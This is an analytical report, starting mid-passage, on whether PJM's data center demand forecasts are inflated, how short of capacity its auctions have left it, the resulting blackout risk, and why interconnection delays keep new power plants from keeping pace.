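Dominion's share falls by almost half by 2030, even though, on the same assumption, demand from its data centers rises from 5.6 gigawatts to nearly 14. Other zones grow faster because they start from so little. The zero and near-zero figures for 2025 may be slightly too low, since some utilities gave PJM no record of existing data centers.

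The same four zones also account for 74 percent of the projected growth in yearly demand between 2026 and 2046, according to Modo Energy's analysis.

### The 2027 forecast

PJM's January 2026 forecast was still its latest as of 20 November 2026. PJM plans to publish the next one in January 2027 and had not yet posted a preliminary version on its *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page. The January 2026 forecast may prove too high for the next few years, because utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

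PJM has tightened its review for the new forecast. Utilities must now ask their large customers whether they have made duplicate requests elsewhere and give state regulators a chance to comment, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Twelve utilities presented their requests on 29 September. The new request form also requires information on whether the developer controls the site, what permits it has and what it has agreed to pay, according to Mooney's *Inputs and Modeling* (2026).

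PJM has also hired Charles River Associates to make an independent forecast of data center demand, the first time it has sought one. The consultants are combining a count of individual projects with an estimate of how much the whole market can grow given limits on power and materials. Their forecast covers every hour from 2027 to 2047 and includes a measure of uncertainty (Stover and Patria, 2026, *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast*). The forecast was on the agenda for PJM's committee on 24 November. PJM intends to weigh it alongside the requests from utilities, which stand to gain from new customers.

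## Is the data center forecast inflated?

The evidence from 2026 suggests that PJM's forecast is somewhat too high for the next few years. It is too early to tell for the 2030s, when demand will depend on how widely people use AI, how much computing that takes, and whether the grid can supply the power. Developers have asked for far more power than they will ever use, but this does not prove that the forecast is inflated, because PJM discounts their requests before including them.

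### Requests, contracts and buildings

A request for power is little more than an inquiry. The developer tells a utility how many megawatts it wants, where and by when, and the utility studies whether its network can deliver them. At this stage the developer may not have a permit, a tenant or even the land. A contract is a bigger step because it obliges the customer to pay. The utility then builds lines and substations while the developer puts up the building, and the computers arrive in stages. The data center adds to the demand that PJM has to meet only when the computers are running.

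Developers have good reasons to request power from several utilities at once. Utilities differ in how soon they can supply it, and a request costs very little compared with building a data center. A developer who asked only one utility could lose years if it refused. Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the resulting surplus requests "ghost projects."

Suppose a developer wants to build one 1,000-megawatt campus and asks three utilities about it. Their lists of requests then total 3,000 megawatts. The developer signs a contract with one utility, and the finished campus draws 700 megawatts, or 70 percent of its maximum, which is the share PJM normally assumes. The requests totaled more than four times the real demand, even though the developer made each one in good faith. If the developer builds in Texas instead, the project adds nothing to demand in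 PJM.

Developers have requested more than 40 gigawatts from Dominion Energy, but PJM's forecast implies that data centers in the whole Dominion zone, including those that buy their power from local cooperatives, will add only about 8 gigawatts of demand between 2025 and 2030. Some of the requested power would probably come after 2030. PJM accepted Dominion's forecast because contracts covered it, so the requests are weak evidence about whether that forecast is too high.

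### Reasons to think the forecast is too high

PJM's forecast still depends on which data centers utilities choose to report. In October 2025, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, complained that utilities used widely varying standards to decide which data centers to include. Even when a utility's standards seemed rigorous, outsiders could not see how far along a project had to be to qualify. The office also found that the utilities' combined requests far exceeded national forecasts of data center construction over the next five years.

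PJM addressed much of the second complaint when it scaled down non-firm requests to fit national projections. The complaint about standards still has merit, because PJM largely relied on the totals from Dominion and AEP, whose zones account for about half of the data center growth it expects by 2030. Utilities also have a financial reason to forecast high demand, because they earn a return on the lines and substations they build for new customers.

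Utilities elsewhere seem to have the same problem. *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads*, a summary of work by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, estimates that American utilities' data center forecasts are roughly 25 gigawatts too high. Grid Strategies based the estimate on market analysts' reports, so its accuracy depends on the analysts' own forecasts.

PJM has accepted part of the criticism. In January 2026, it lowered its near-term forecast, cutting the figure for summer 2028 by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6 percent, according to Utility Dive. Its executives had been warning that the forecasts they received from utilities had grown to irrational levels, Bloomberg reported at the time.

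The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues in *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* that the cut is evidence that checking for commitments works and a reason to doubt talk of a crisis. It suggests that the shortfall for the year beginning in June 2027 could become a surplus. That is optimistic, because the new forecast still left a shortfall of about 2.6 gigawatts, down from 6.6. The paper also gives the checks too much credit, since large loads explained less than half of the reduction for the summer of 2026.

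### Reasons to think the growth is real

For the years covered by the next capacity auctions, PJM counts only firm projects, meaning those with signed contracts. These projects are much better evidence of future demand than requests are, because a customer who has signed a contract has something to lose by withdrawing.

PJM also kept its long-run forecast high after it tightened its checks. Its estimate of peak demand in 2030 rose from 158 gigawatts in the 2023 forecast to 183 in the 2026 forecast, according to FactSet, a financial data company. The 2026 estimate was only slightly lower than the previous year's. If the tighter checks had shown that the boom was mostly imaginary, it should have fallen much closer to 158 gigawatts.

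However, the long-run figure is weaker evidence than the contracts because it includes less certain projects. PJM adds these in later years, at a discount (S&P Global, 2026). Some of the steep growth from 2030 comes from this rule and would appear even if developers' plans had not changed.

### What the meters show

PJM's first comparison of its data center forecasts with actual use, the *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026), covers the July 2025 peak. Total data center demand at that peak slightly exceeded the forecast PJM had made six months earlier. The report also breaks down the difference by zone. PJM gets frequent questions about how certain its forecasts are and plans to publish a new comparison every May.

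| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mostly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| These four zones | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

Demand in these four zones was 8 percent higher than PJM had forecast. Most of the excess was in the Dominion zone, where the worry about inflated requests is greatest. PJM's forecast may also have included a few large customers other than data centers. If so, it underestimated data center demand by slightly more.

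These figures are evidence against the idea that data centers, once built, use much less power than utilities expect, but they do not resolve the doubts about unbuilt projects. The utilities supplied the data on actual use, and PJM published none for Pennsylvania's PPL zone, where it expects some of the fastest growth. A proper test would compare a forecast with actual demand several years later. On PJM's schedule, the report on the summer of 2028 would come out in May 2029, long after PJM has to buy capacity for that summer.

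### The Charles River Associates review

PJM hired Charles River Associates after PJM's board called for more use of outside reviewers (Bobbio, 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*). In August 2026, Stover and Patria presented the firm's method and draft assumptions to PJM's forecasting committee, but they did not yet have a final forecast (Stover and Patria, 2026, *LAS Meeting*).

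The consultants first estimate how much power the country's data centers would need if nothing held back construction. They expect this demand to grow by 17 percent a year until 2032 and by 3 percent a year after that. The slowdown comes mostly from their assumptions about AI.

| Type of computing | Growth in power demand per year, to 2032 | After 2032 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computing | 6% | 4% | Growth continues at the pace of 2015–2021 |
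| Training AI models | 10% | −2% | Developers run out of public data and turn to smaller models |
| Using AI models | 75% | 6% | AI spreads as the internet did, but faster |

In their projection, power demand for training falls by 2 percent a year after 2030 because chip efficiency grows slightly faster than the amount of computing. They assume that the computing needed for each major model grows by 7.5 percent a year and the number of such models by 11 percent, so total computing grows by about 19 percent. They also assume that chips become 34 percent faster each year but draw 10 percent more power, so computing per watt rises by about 22 percent.

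A modest change would reverse that result: if the computing used to train each model grew by 20 percent a year instead of 7.5 percent, power demand for training would rise by about 9 percent a year. Stover and Patria expect growth to slow because developers will have used up the available public data, probably by 2028. That seems a weak basis for a 20-year forecast, since developers can also train models on data generated by other models or by rewarding them for succeeding at practice tasks.

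Stover and Patria's forecast of AI use starts from surveys suggesting that about half of Americans used AI for personal purposes in 2025 and 40 percent used it at work. They expect personal use to reach 90 percent around 2032 and work use to do so around 2041. To estimate how much each person will use AI, they rely on the growth of mobile internet traffic. This is a rough guide at best, because an AI agent that works on a task for hours can use far more computing than a person asking a few questions.

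Demand could also turn out lower. In the consultants' slow-adoption scenario, only 60 percent of people use AI personally in 2040, compared with 95 percent in their main case. Use at work reaches 55 percent instead of 80, and the number of new models grows half as fast.

Stover and Patria also ask how much of this demand suppliers could meet. The research firm Omdia examined chip production for them and found that the supply gap for a critical packaging material would reach 40 percent by 2028. High-performance memory for AI chips is also fully allocated, which limits new projects. Metals look like a smaller obstacle, although copper supply could be tight until 2030. The consultants also find that PJM will not have enough power to serve all the growth in its January 2026 forecast.

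When one of these limits holds demand back, their method applies the next year's growth to the lower amount. Suppose developers want 100 gigawatts in one year, chip supply allows only 90, and demand would normally grow by 17 percent. The next year's demand becomes 105 gigawatts instead of 117. Stover and Patria assume that the unmet demand is partly lost to delays, higher prices and more efficient computing, so it doesn't return when the limit eases. If customers instead wait for chips or power, the forecast will be too low.

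Relying on this kind of forecast also risks circular reasoning, because a power shortage lowers the forecast. If PJM used the lower forecast to decide how much capacity to buy, it would buy less and could prolong the shortage. The consultants' method is well suited to predicting what developers will manage to build, but to decide how many power plants the region needs, PJM would also want to know how much power customers would use if it were available.

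For individual projects, Charles River's approach looks better than PJM's simple halving of non-firm requests. The consultants combine the utilities' lists with commercial databases to find duplicates, and they treat one company's buildings within two miles of each other as a single campus. They sort projects by how advanced they are and estimate each one's chance of completion from the record of earlier projects. They found that larger campuses take longer to fill, with some not reaching full demand until 2036, so a very large site with a genuine contract may still add little to peak demand in 2028.

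### The autumn 2026 reductions

Utilities submitted new figures for the 2027 forecast in September, and many of the near-term numbers were lower. PJM's initial target for its planned "backstop", a one-time purchase of new supply outside the regular capacity auction, was 6,800 megawatts. After the reductions, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, Howland reported on 3 November.

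That would be a 91 percent fall in the shortage, which is a small difference between two large numbers, supply and demand. The drop of about 6.2 gigawatts is less than 4 percent of the peak PJM had forecast for the summer of 2028, so a modest error in the demand forecast can create or remove most of a shortage. The fall does not mean that 91 percent of the expected data centers have disappeared.

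The 630 megawatts is also Jefferies' low estimate, not a PJM target. PJM could still adjust the utilities' figures, and it planned to explain in November how it was using them, according to PJM Inside Lines.

The lower totals do not show what happened to the missing projects. Some may have been duplicate requests, which utilities now have to ask customers about. Others may be delayed by the shortages of chips and power that Stover and Patria describe, even though their developers still intend to finish them. Others may have been reclassified. A project that PJM classifies as non-firm can drop out of the forecast for 2028 even if its developer has changed nothing.

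Cost may also have made utilities more cautious in their forecasts. Under the plan that PJM (2026) announced in July, each area would pay a share of the backstop purchase based on its forecast growth between the summers of 2026 and 2028, and that share would stay fixed for 15 years. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM’s Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* had predicted that forecasts might become more conservative once they carried real costs. However, the July plan based the shares on the January 2026 forecast, so a utility that submitted a lower figure in September could not have reduced its share that way and could only have helped to shrink the total.

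Delay and reclassification probably explain a good part of the reduction, because PJM's January 2026 forecast followed the same pattern of lower demand at first and higher demand later. The 2027 forecast should make this clearer. If PJM lowers its estimates for 2028 but not for the early 2030s, most of the projects have probably been delayed or reclassified. If it lowers both, more of them were probably never going to be built.

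### The proposed registry

PJM has no complete list of the large customers on its grid. In July 2026 its board proposed a registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The registry would record where each customer is, which utility area it belongs to and whether it has its own power supply.

PJM's members had endorsed a voluntary registry to match large customers with new power plants. The board rejected that idea because it would not give enough assurance that the region could cover its shortage. The board instead wanted PJM to use the registry from June 2027 to identify large customers without their own generation, whose power PJM could cut early in a shortage. In October, FERC rejected the plan to cut those customers' power.

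A registry could still improve the forecast. With the locations in one place, PJM could more easily spot two utilities claiming the same project and could compare each customer's plans with its later electricity use. The registry would not show whether a developer was also negotiating with a utility in Texas or had the money to build.

### The cost of guessing wrong

A forecast that is too high makes PJM try to buy too much capacity, which raises the price for everyone. PJM's market monitor estimated that forecasts of speculative data centers raised prices in the December 2025 auction by 61 percent, while existing and committed data centers raised them by only 4 percent, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). By July 2026, the monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from four auctions to data centers, according to Howland's *Data centers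 drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

These figures measure the cost of planning for data centers, not the cost of forecasting them badly. PJM buys capacity for future years, so it has to count some data centers that have not been built yet. The forecast is right if developers finish them on time; otherwise, some of the demand was what RTO Insider calls a "mirage," and customers paid for capacity they didn't need.

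In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead would threaten reliability and could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The autumn reductions strengthen their case, because an auction based on the older forecast could buy capacity for demand that utilities no longer expect. However, removing every data center would make the forecast too low, since many are already running or under contract. Removing them makes more sense if data centers have to bring their own power or wait for it.

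A forecast that is too low could leave PJM without enough power plants, and it can take years to build more. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) reports on a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year. PJM plans for one such day in ten years. The risk will be lower if developers build fewer data centers than expected or PJM makes some of them wait to connect.

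## How short of power is PJM, and how likely are blackouts?

PJM has enough power for an ordinary hot or cold day but has failed to secure the reserve it wants for a very bad one. After its latest auction, in July 2026, it was 6.8 gigawatts, or 4.4 percent, short of the accredited capacity it needs for the year beginning in June 2028. The shortfall makes rolling blackouts more likely in severe weather. How much more likely depends on how many data centers developers finish by then and how many power plants fail at once.

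### From a blackout standard to megawatts

PJM's planning standard is a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1 days a year, which means that supply falls short of demand on an average of one day in ten years in PJM's simulations. The standard doesn't account for the length or extent of a shortage, so an hour-long shortage in one city counts the same as a ten-hour shortage across 13 states. NERC and its regional affiliate, ReliabilityFirst, require PJM to use this standard when it studies how much capacity it needs (PJM 2025), but whether PJM obtains that capacity depends on its auctions.

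If shortages occur on an average of 0.1 days a year, the chance of any shortage in a given year is at most 10 percent. The chance is lower if shortage days tend to cluster, as they do in a long freeze.

PJM's simulations reuse the weather scenarios from its demand forecast (Graf, 2025, *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*). PJM compares demand in each hour with the output it could expect from its plants, then counts the days with a shortfall.

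Graf, PJM's chief economist, says the reason for this approach is that plants tend to fail together. If a grid had 100 equal plants, and each was broken a tenth of the time independently of the others, the chance of finding 24 or more broken at a given moment would be about one in 25,000. During Winter Storm Elliott, 24 percent of PJM's capacity failed at once. A model that treated breakdowns as unrelated would badly underestimate the risk.

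PJM then looks for the reserve at which simulated shortages average one day in ten years. For 2028/29 (June 2028 to May 2029), that reserve is 20 percent of expected peak demand.

PJM rates each type of power plant by how much it helps in the hours when shortages occur. For 2026/27, it rated nuclear plants at about 95 percent of their maximum output, coal plants at a little over 80 percent and solar farms at around 10 percent. It rated gas turbines that rely on their pipeline at about 60 percent, and those that can switch to oil at nearly 80 percent because they can keep running when a freeze interrupts the gas supply.

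The ratings are marginal, meaning they measure how much one more megawatt of a given type would reduce the risk, given the plants PJM already has. The first solar farms on a grid help a good deal on summer afternoons. Once there are many, the remaining risk moves to evenings and winter mornings, when another solar farm adds little. A plant's rating can therefore change even if the plant stays the same. The rating of PJM's reference plant, a gas-fired turbine, will fall from 79 percent for 2028/29 to 76 percent for 2029/30.

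PJM converts the reserve into a purchase target in two steps, which it sets out in PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026):

- Pool requirement = (1 + reserve) × average rating of all plants
- Reliability requirement = expected peak × pool requirement

For 2028/29, the average rating is about 78.3 percent. The pool requirement is 1.20 × 0.783, or about 0.940. Multiplying this by the expected peak of 165,954 megawatts gives a reliability requirement of 156,013 megawatts.

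PJM wants less accredited capacity than its expected peak demand, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Plants with 156,013 megawatts of accredited capacity have a maximum output of about 199,100 megawatts, 20 percent above the peak. Their ratings are lower because PJM bases them on the riskiest hours, many of which come on winter mornings when demand is below the summer peak.

The reported shortfall depends on this model, because an error in it would change the requirement without any change in the grid. The consulting firm E3 (2025) compared the model with industry best practice and gave PJM a list of possible improvements. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) are much more critical in *Full of Cold Air*. They spent six months reconstructing the model with colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis, and they estimate that the model's errors cost customers $12 billion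 between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own version, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's.

### The auction record

The table compares the reserve PJM wanted with the reserve it achieved. Most of the figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve achieved includes plants belonging to utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction.

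| Year | Reserve wanted | Reserve achieved | Shortfall (MW of accredited capacity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 14.7% | 21.5% | None |
| 2023/24 | 14.9% | 20.3% | None |
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% | None |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% | None |
| 2026/27 | 19.1% | 18.9% | About 210 |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 6,517 |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 6,831 |

Both a smaller reserve and a higher target contribute to PJM's shortfall. Its 14.7 percent reserve for 2028/29 would have just met its target for 2021/22, though the comparison is loose because PJM changed how it rates plants in between. PJM had good reason to raise the target, since Winter Storm Elliott showed that its older studies had underestimated winter risk.

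Sources disagree about whether PJM fell short of its target for 2026/27. PJM's July 2026 report lists the target as 18.6 percent, which would mean a small surplus. *27/28 BRA Results*, by PJM's Langbein (2025), puts it at 19.1 percent. The higher target is consistent with the market monitor's estimate, reported by Utility Dive, of a shortfall of about 210 megawatts. Either way, the gap is only about 0.1 percent of the requirement. The American Public Power Association says PJM as a whole fell short only in the two auctions since then.

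Early reports such as Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM Capacity Auction Signals Higher Electricity Costs in 2026* (2025) gave a shortfall of 6,623 megawatts for 2027/28, the difference between the 152,400 PJM required and the 145,777 it secured. In February, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) lowered the shortfall to 6,517 because some customers had committed to cut their use by 106.5 megawatts automatically when prices rise, and PJM subtracts that amount from the requirement.

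PJM's lower forecast of January 2026 narrowed the 2027/28 shortfall to about 2.6 gigawatts. The 6.8-gigawatt shortfall for 2028/29 already includes that forecast, so the two shortfalls are less similar than they look in the table. The 2028/29 shortfall may also shrink, since utilities lowered their own forecasts in September.

Between the last two auctions, PJM increased its purchases by 3.7 gigawatts but ended up slightly further from its target. New plants and upgrades supplied only about 0.5 gigawatts. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for existing plants and from plants whose owners had previously left them out of the auction. Higher ratings do little to close the gap because PJM also uses the average rating to calculate the requirement, which rose by 3.6 gigawatts even though the expected peak rose by only 1.4.

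PJM also rejected offers of about 1.3 gigawatts in the July auction, mainly because they were above its price cap. Even if it had accepted every offer, it would have been about 5.6 gigawatts short. A higher cap might have attracted more offers, but PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, which is too little time to build most large plants.

PJM scheduled its next auction, which covers 2029/30, for December 2026 and had not announced a result by 5 December. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) put the expected peak at 171,916 megawatts, up about 6,000 from the year before, and the requirement at 158,712 megawatts. If PJM secured the same 149,182 megawatts as in July, it would be about 9,500 megawatts short. Lower ratings for existing plants could widen the gap, while a lower demand forecast would narrow it. If the reserve is again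 more than one percentage point below target, PJM's rules will require a special auction for more supply.

### What a shortfall means on a bad day

A failed auction leaves PJM with what it calls "slimmer reserves" and a higher risk of blackouts, though it doesn't make one certain. As a rough guide, with a 20 percent reserve, PJM could lose 16.7 percent of its supply at the expected 2028 peak and still meet demand, compared with 12.8 percent with a 14.7 percent reserve. These figures count demand response as supply and solar panels at full output, so the losses PJM could actually withstand are smaller.

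| Share of supply out at the 2028 peak | With the 20% reserve PJM wanted | With the 14.7% it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 9.65% (as in June 2025) | 14.0 GW to spare | 6.0 GW to spare |
| 15% | 3.3 GW to spare | 4.2 GW short |
| 24% (as in Elliott) | 14.6 GW short | 21.3 GW short |

PJM would get through a heat wave like the one in June 2025 with either reserve, though the smaller one would leave much less to spare. If roughly 13 to 17 percent of supply were out, PJM would have to cut power to some customers with the smaller reserve but not with the larger one. If plants failed during a summer peak at the rate they did in Winter Storm Elliott, PJM would be short with either reserve, but it would have to disconnect more customers with the smaller one.

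Such days are rare, but they lead to shortages more often when the reserve is small. Moderately bad days are more common than terrible ones, so each additional gigawatt of missing capacity tends to add more shortage days than the last.

### The Pennsylvania study

The consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics estimated the odds of blackouts in a study that the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission released in September 2026. Synapse modeled which plants companies would build and retire through 2040, and tested how reliable the grid would be through 2030. It compared three scenarios.

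| Scenario | Main assumptions | Modeled shortage days in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | PJM's January 2026 demand forecast, no new policies, supply slowly improves | 0.59 |
| High load and low supply | Even more data centers, with supply constrained through 2040 | 13.20 |
| No new data centers | Developers build none after 2026 | Below 0.1 |

In the reference scenario, PJM misses its standard every year from 2027 through 2030, and by 2030 it has nearly six times as many shortage days as the standard allows. If those days came independently, the chance of at least one in 2030 would be about 45 percent. The chance would be lower if several came in the same storm, and operators might cover a small shortage with emergency measures the model leaves out. Even so, the risk would be far above what PJM considers acceptable. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, compared it to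 "running the grid at the red line", according to The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages unless supply keeps pace* (2026).

The third scenario is unrealistic, since many data centers are already under construction, but it helps identify the cause of the shortages in the other two. In it, PJM has the same aging plants and still meets its standard. Synapse also attributes those shortages mainly to data centers.

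The worst case depends on data centers adding more than 200 million megawatt-hours of yearly demand between 2029 and 2030, which is more than all of Pennsylvania used in 2025. That increase averages about 23 gigawatts over a year, nearly three times what all the data centers in PJM drew at the July 2025 peak and about three-quarters of the most that PJM thought data centers might add in five years. Shortages of chips and memory make such a large increase in one year very unlikely.

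Someone would also have to keep connecting data centers that the grid couldn't serve. In the same scenario, local generators fall 2 to 19 percent short of PJM's total electricity needs from 2031 to 2040. A shortage that large would last far beyond a few peak hours. Long before then, regulators would probably make new customers wait or bring their own power. The 13-day figure is best read as a warning about what would happen if demand surged, supply stalled and nobody intervened.

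The reference scenario deserves more attention, but Synapse took PJM's demand forecast as given, so the scenario isn't independent evidence about demand. Synapse attributes the poor result for 2030 mainly to a surge in data centers that year. Part of that surge occurs because PJM leaves most non-firm projects out of its forecast until 2030, so the jump in risk is partly artificial, although the projects may well be real.

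*The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (O'Leary, 2026), published by the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank, challenges PJM's demand forecast more broadly. It cites the energy analytics firm Enverus, which expects peak demand in PJM to grow only about half as much by 2046 as PJM does. The two forecasts differ most over the next five years. Enverus has power producers among its clients, so it has no obvious reason to play down demand. If Enverus is right, the risk of shortages in 2030 would probably fall by more than half, because the number of shortage days rises faster than demand.

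O'Leary also argues that PJM's 20 percent reserve already guards against shortages, but this is less persuasive. PJM would need the reserve to cover plant failures and extreme weather even if its demand forecast were perfect, and it secured less than 20 percent in the last two auctions. A PJM spokesperson's agreement with the study's findings adds little support, since Synapse used PJM's own forecast.

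### What NERC expects

NERC's 2025 long-term assessment also identified a risk that power plants would retire and demand would grow faster than companies could add new supply, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electric Power Outlook for Pennsylvania 2025-2030* (2026). NERC had earlier warned that extreme weather could cause operating problems as soon as 2026, the commission reported in 2025.

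NERC's more recent warnings cover the whole country. According to headlines in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*, NERC forecast that new data centers would help raise peak demand by 24 percent, and its president called grid reliability a "five-alarm fire". NERC has also warned that delays in connecting data centers make demand harder to forecast.

NERC relies heavily on data from grid operators, including their demand forecasts. Its assessment therefore supports PJM's view of the balance between power plants and demand, but it can't show whether PJM expects too many data centers. If PJM's forecast is too high, NERC's warning and Synapse's reference scenario probably both overstate the risk.

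### Why the summer outlook was reassuring

PJM (2026) told Pennsylvania's regulator in a readiness report that its review before the summer of 2026 had found "no reliability concerns" even if demand reached 169.1 gigawatts, about 3.5 gigawatts above the 2006 record. On 14 July 2026, PJM announced that its auction had fallen 6.8 gigawatts short.

The comfortable margin for summer 2026 and the failed auctions apply to different years. That summer is part of 2026/27, for which PJM had met nearly all of its requirement. The failed auctions are for the years beginning in June 2027 and June 2028, when PJM expects more data centers to be running.

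PJM also used different tests for the summer and the auction. For the summer, it checked whether the grid could meet particular levels of demand. For the auction, it calculated how much capacity would limit shortages to one day in ten years, across decades of weather and all seasons. A grid can pass the summer test and still fail the auction's because of possible shortages in winter, such as on a January morning.

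PJM could still need emergency measures even after a finding of no concerns. With about 182 gigawatts of generating capacity, it would have roughly 13 gigawatts to spare at a demand of 169 gigawatts. Outages in the June 2025 heat wave came to 17.9 gigawatts. If the same amount failed again, PJM would need about 5 gigawatts of demand response or imports to avoid disconnecting customers. Demand response alone could cover that gap, but it would take most of what PJM has.

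The outlook for the coming winter is similar. On 5 November 2026, PJM (2026) said it should have enough power under expected conditions, though its reserves were shrinking. It forecast peak demand of about 147.5 gigawatts, which would be a winter record, and expected to have 182.4 gigawatts of capacity. It also expected to export about 3.2 gigawatts to its neighbors.

That leaves 31.7 gigawatts to cover plant failures. If outages peaked at 16.1 gigawatts, as they did in the cold spell of January 2024, PJM would have about 15.6 gigawatts to spare. If 46 gigawatts failed, as in Winter Storm Elliott, it would be about 11 gigawatts short even after stopping all exports. Its demand response of just under 8 gigawatts would not fill that gap, and its neighbors might have no power to sell.

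## Why are new power plants not keeping up?

Developers can finish a data center in 18 to 24 months, but the typical new power plant in PJM's territory enters service five years after PJM approves its connection to the grid. Even the fastest 15 percent take two to three years. These figures come from *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM*, an analysis by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Plant developers have often waited several years just to get PJM's approval. *PJM States Urge Action as Interconnection Delays Threaten Reliability* (Cricco, 2026) reports that Ohio's Trumbull Energy Center, a large gas plant, started up in December 2025, ten years after its developer proposed it.

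NRDC gives the example of a developer who decided to build a plant on 31 July 2024, the day after an auction sharply raised capacity prices. PJM was not taking new applications, so the developer had to wait until April 2026 to apply. PJM would approve the plant in early 2028 at the earliest, and construction would take at least two more years, so the plant could not deliver power before 2030. A data center begun on the same day would have opened by the summer of 2026.

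NRDC adds that the plant would not lower capacity prices until 2033, because PJM aims to hold its auctions three years ahead. Prices may fall sooner than that, since PJM held its last two auctions less than two years ahead. The risk of blackouts would fall as soon as the plant started running, whatever happened to prices.

The next table shows the maximum output, in megawatts, of the plants that developers have finished. It comes from *Construction Metrics* (Embert, 2026), a presentation by a PJM engineer.

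| Year | Natural gas | Solar | All others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,983 | 1,074 | 0 | 3,056 |
| 2023 | 3,279 | 1,301 | 397 | 4,977 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4,451 | 329 | 4,785 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2,713 | 304 | 3,017 |
| 2026, to May | 940 | 847 | 29 | 1,815 |

Solar farms made up 7.2 gigawatts, or 92 percent, of the capacity added in 2024 and 2025. PJM rates solar at about 10 percent of its full capacity, so those farms count for roughly 0.7 gigawatts of accredited capacity. Developers added almost no gas plants in those two years. By contrast, PJM thought data centers might add up to 6 gigawatts of demand a year.

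### How the queue works

Before a new plant can connect, PJM has to study whether the transmission lines can carry its output. If they can't, PJM works out what upgrades the grid needs and how much they would cost. The projects waiting for these studies form the interconnection queue.

Until 2023, PJM studied projects one by one in the order they arrived. Suppose three plants apply and the local line has room for only two. PJM tells the third developer to pay for a bigger line. If the first developer then withdraws, the third no longer needs the upgrade, and PJM has to redo the study. Cricco notes that withdrawals were common because developers could enter speculative projects with little money down and leave without a penalty.

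This system could handle a modest number of large plants. From about 2018, developers of solar farms, wind farms and batteries sent in far more requests than PJM could study. By early 2022, more than 300 gigawatts of projects were waiting, and 95 percent of that was renewable energy or storage, according to *PJM Stalled the Clean Energy Transition* by Advanced Energy United, a trade group for clean energy companies.

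In 2022, PJM stopped studying new requests to connect to the grid while it worked through its backlog. Developers kept applying, and PJM later asked them to reapply under new rules, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *As PJM reopens interconnection queue* (2026). The halt lasted about four years, and the data center boom began during that time.

In July 2023, PJM started moving to a system it calls "first-ready, first-served." It now studies projects in groups, so it can see their combined effect on the grid. Developers must show that they control their project site and put down substantial deposits. At set points in the study, they see updated results and decide whether to continue.

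PJM dealt with the oldest requests first. Developers who applied between April 2018 and October 2020 received their agreements in late 2025, after waiting five to seven and a half years. The group ended with 84 projects totaling 14.3 gigawatts, according to Modo Energy (2025). Gas made up only 3 percent of the output in the draft agreements PJM sent this group, the American Public Power Association reported.

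A second group of older requests is still under study. It began with 607 projects, and 278 of them, totaling about 30 gigawatts, remained in July 2026, according to Modo Energy's *PJM's interconnection queue* (2026). PJM expects to complete agreements for the remaining projects in February 2027. Every old request has either left the queue or entered a study, which is the only sense in which PJM's claim to have no backlog left is true.

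### The 2026 round

When PJM reopened the queue, it received 811 requests totaling 220 gigawatts by the deadline of 27 April 2026 (PJM, 2026). That is more than the capacity of all the plants now on its grid. When the first study phase began on 28 September, 617 projects totaling 168.6 gigawatts remained, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026).

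| Type of plant | Requests in April | Gigawatts in April | Projects left in September | Gigawatts left in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 157 | 105.8 | 124 | 81.1 |
| Storage | 349 | 66.5 | 265 | 50.1 |
| Nuclear | 27 | 17.9 | 25 | 17.6 |
| Solar | 142 | 14.8 | 101 | 9.4 |
| Solar with storage | 45 | 8.9 | 29 | 6.0 |
| Wind | 65 | 4.7 | 58 | 3.5 |
| Hydro and other | 26 | 0.7 | 15 | 0.9 |

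Nearly a quarter of the proposed output dropped out before PJM began its studies. Some projects failed PJM's initial checks, and developers who withdrew before the first phase got their deposits back, so they committed to little by applying in April.

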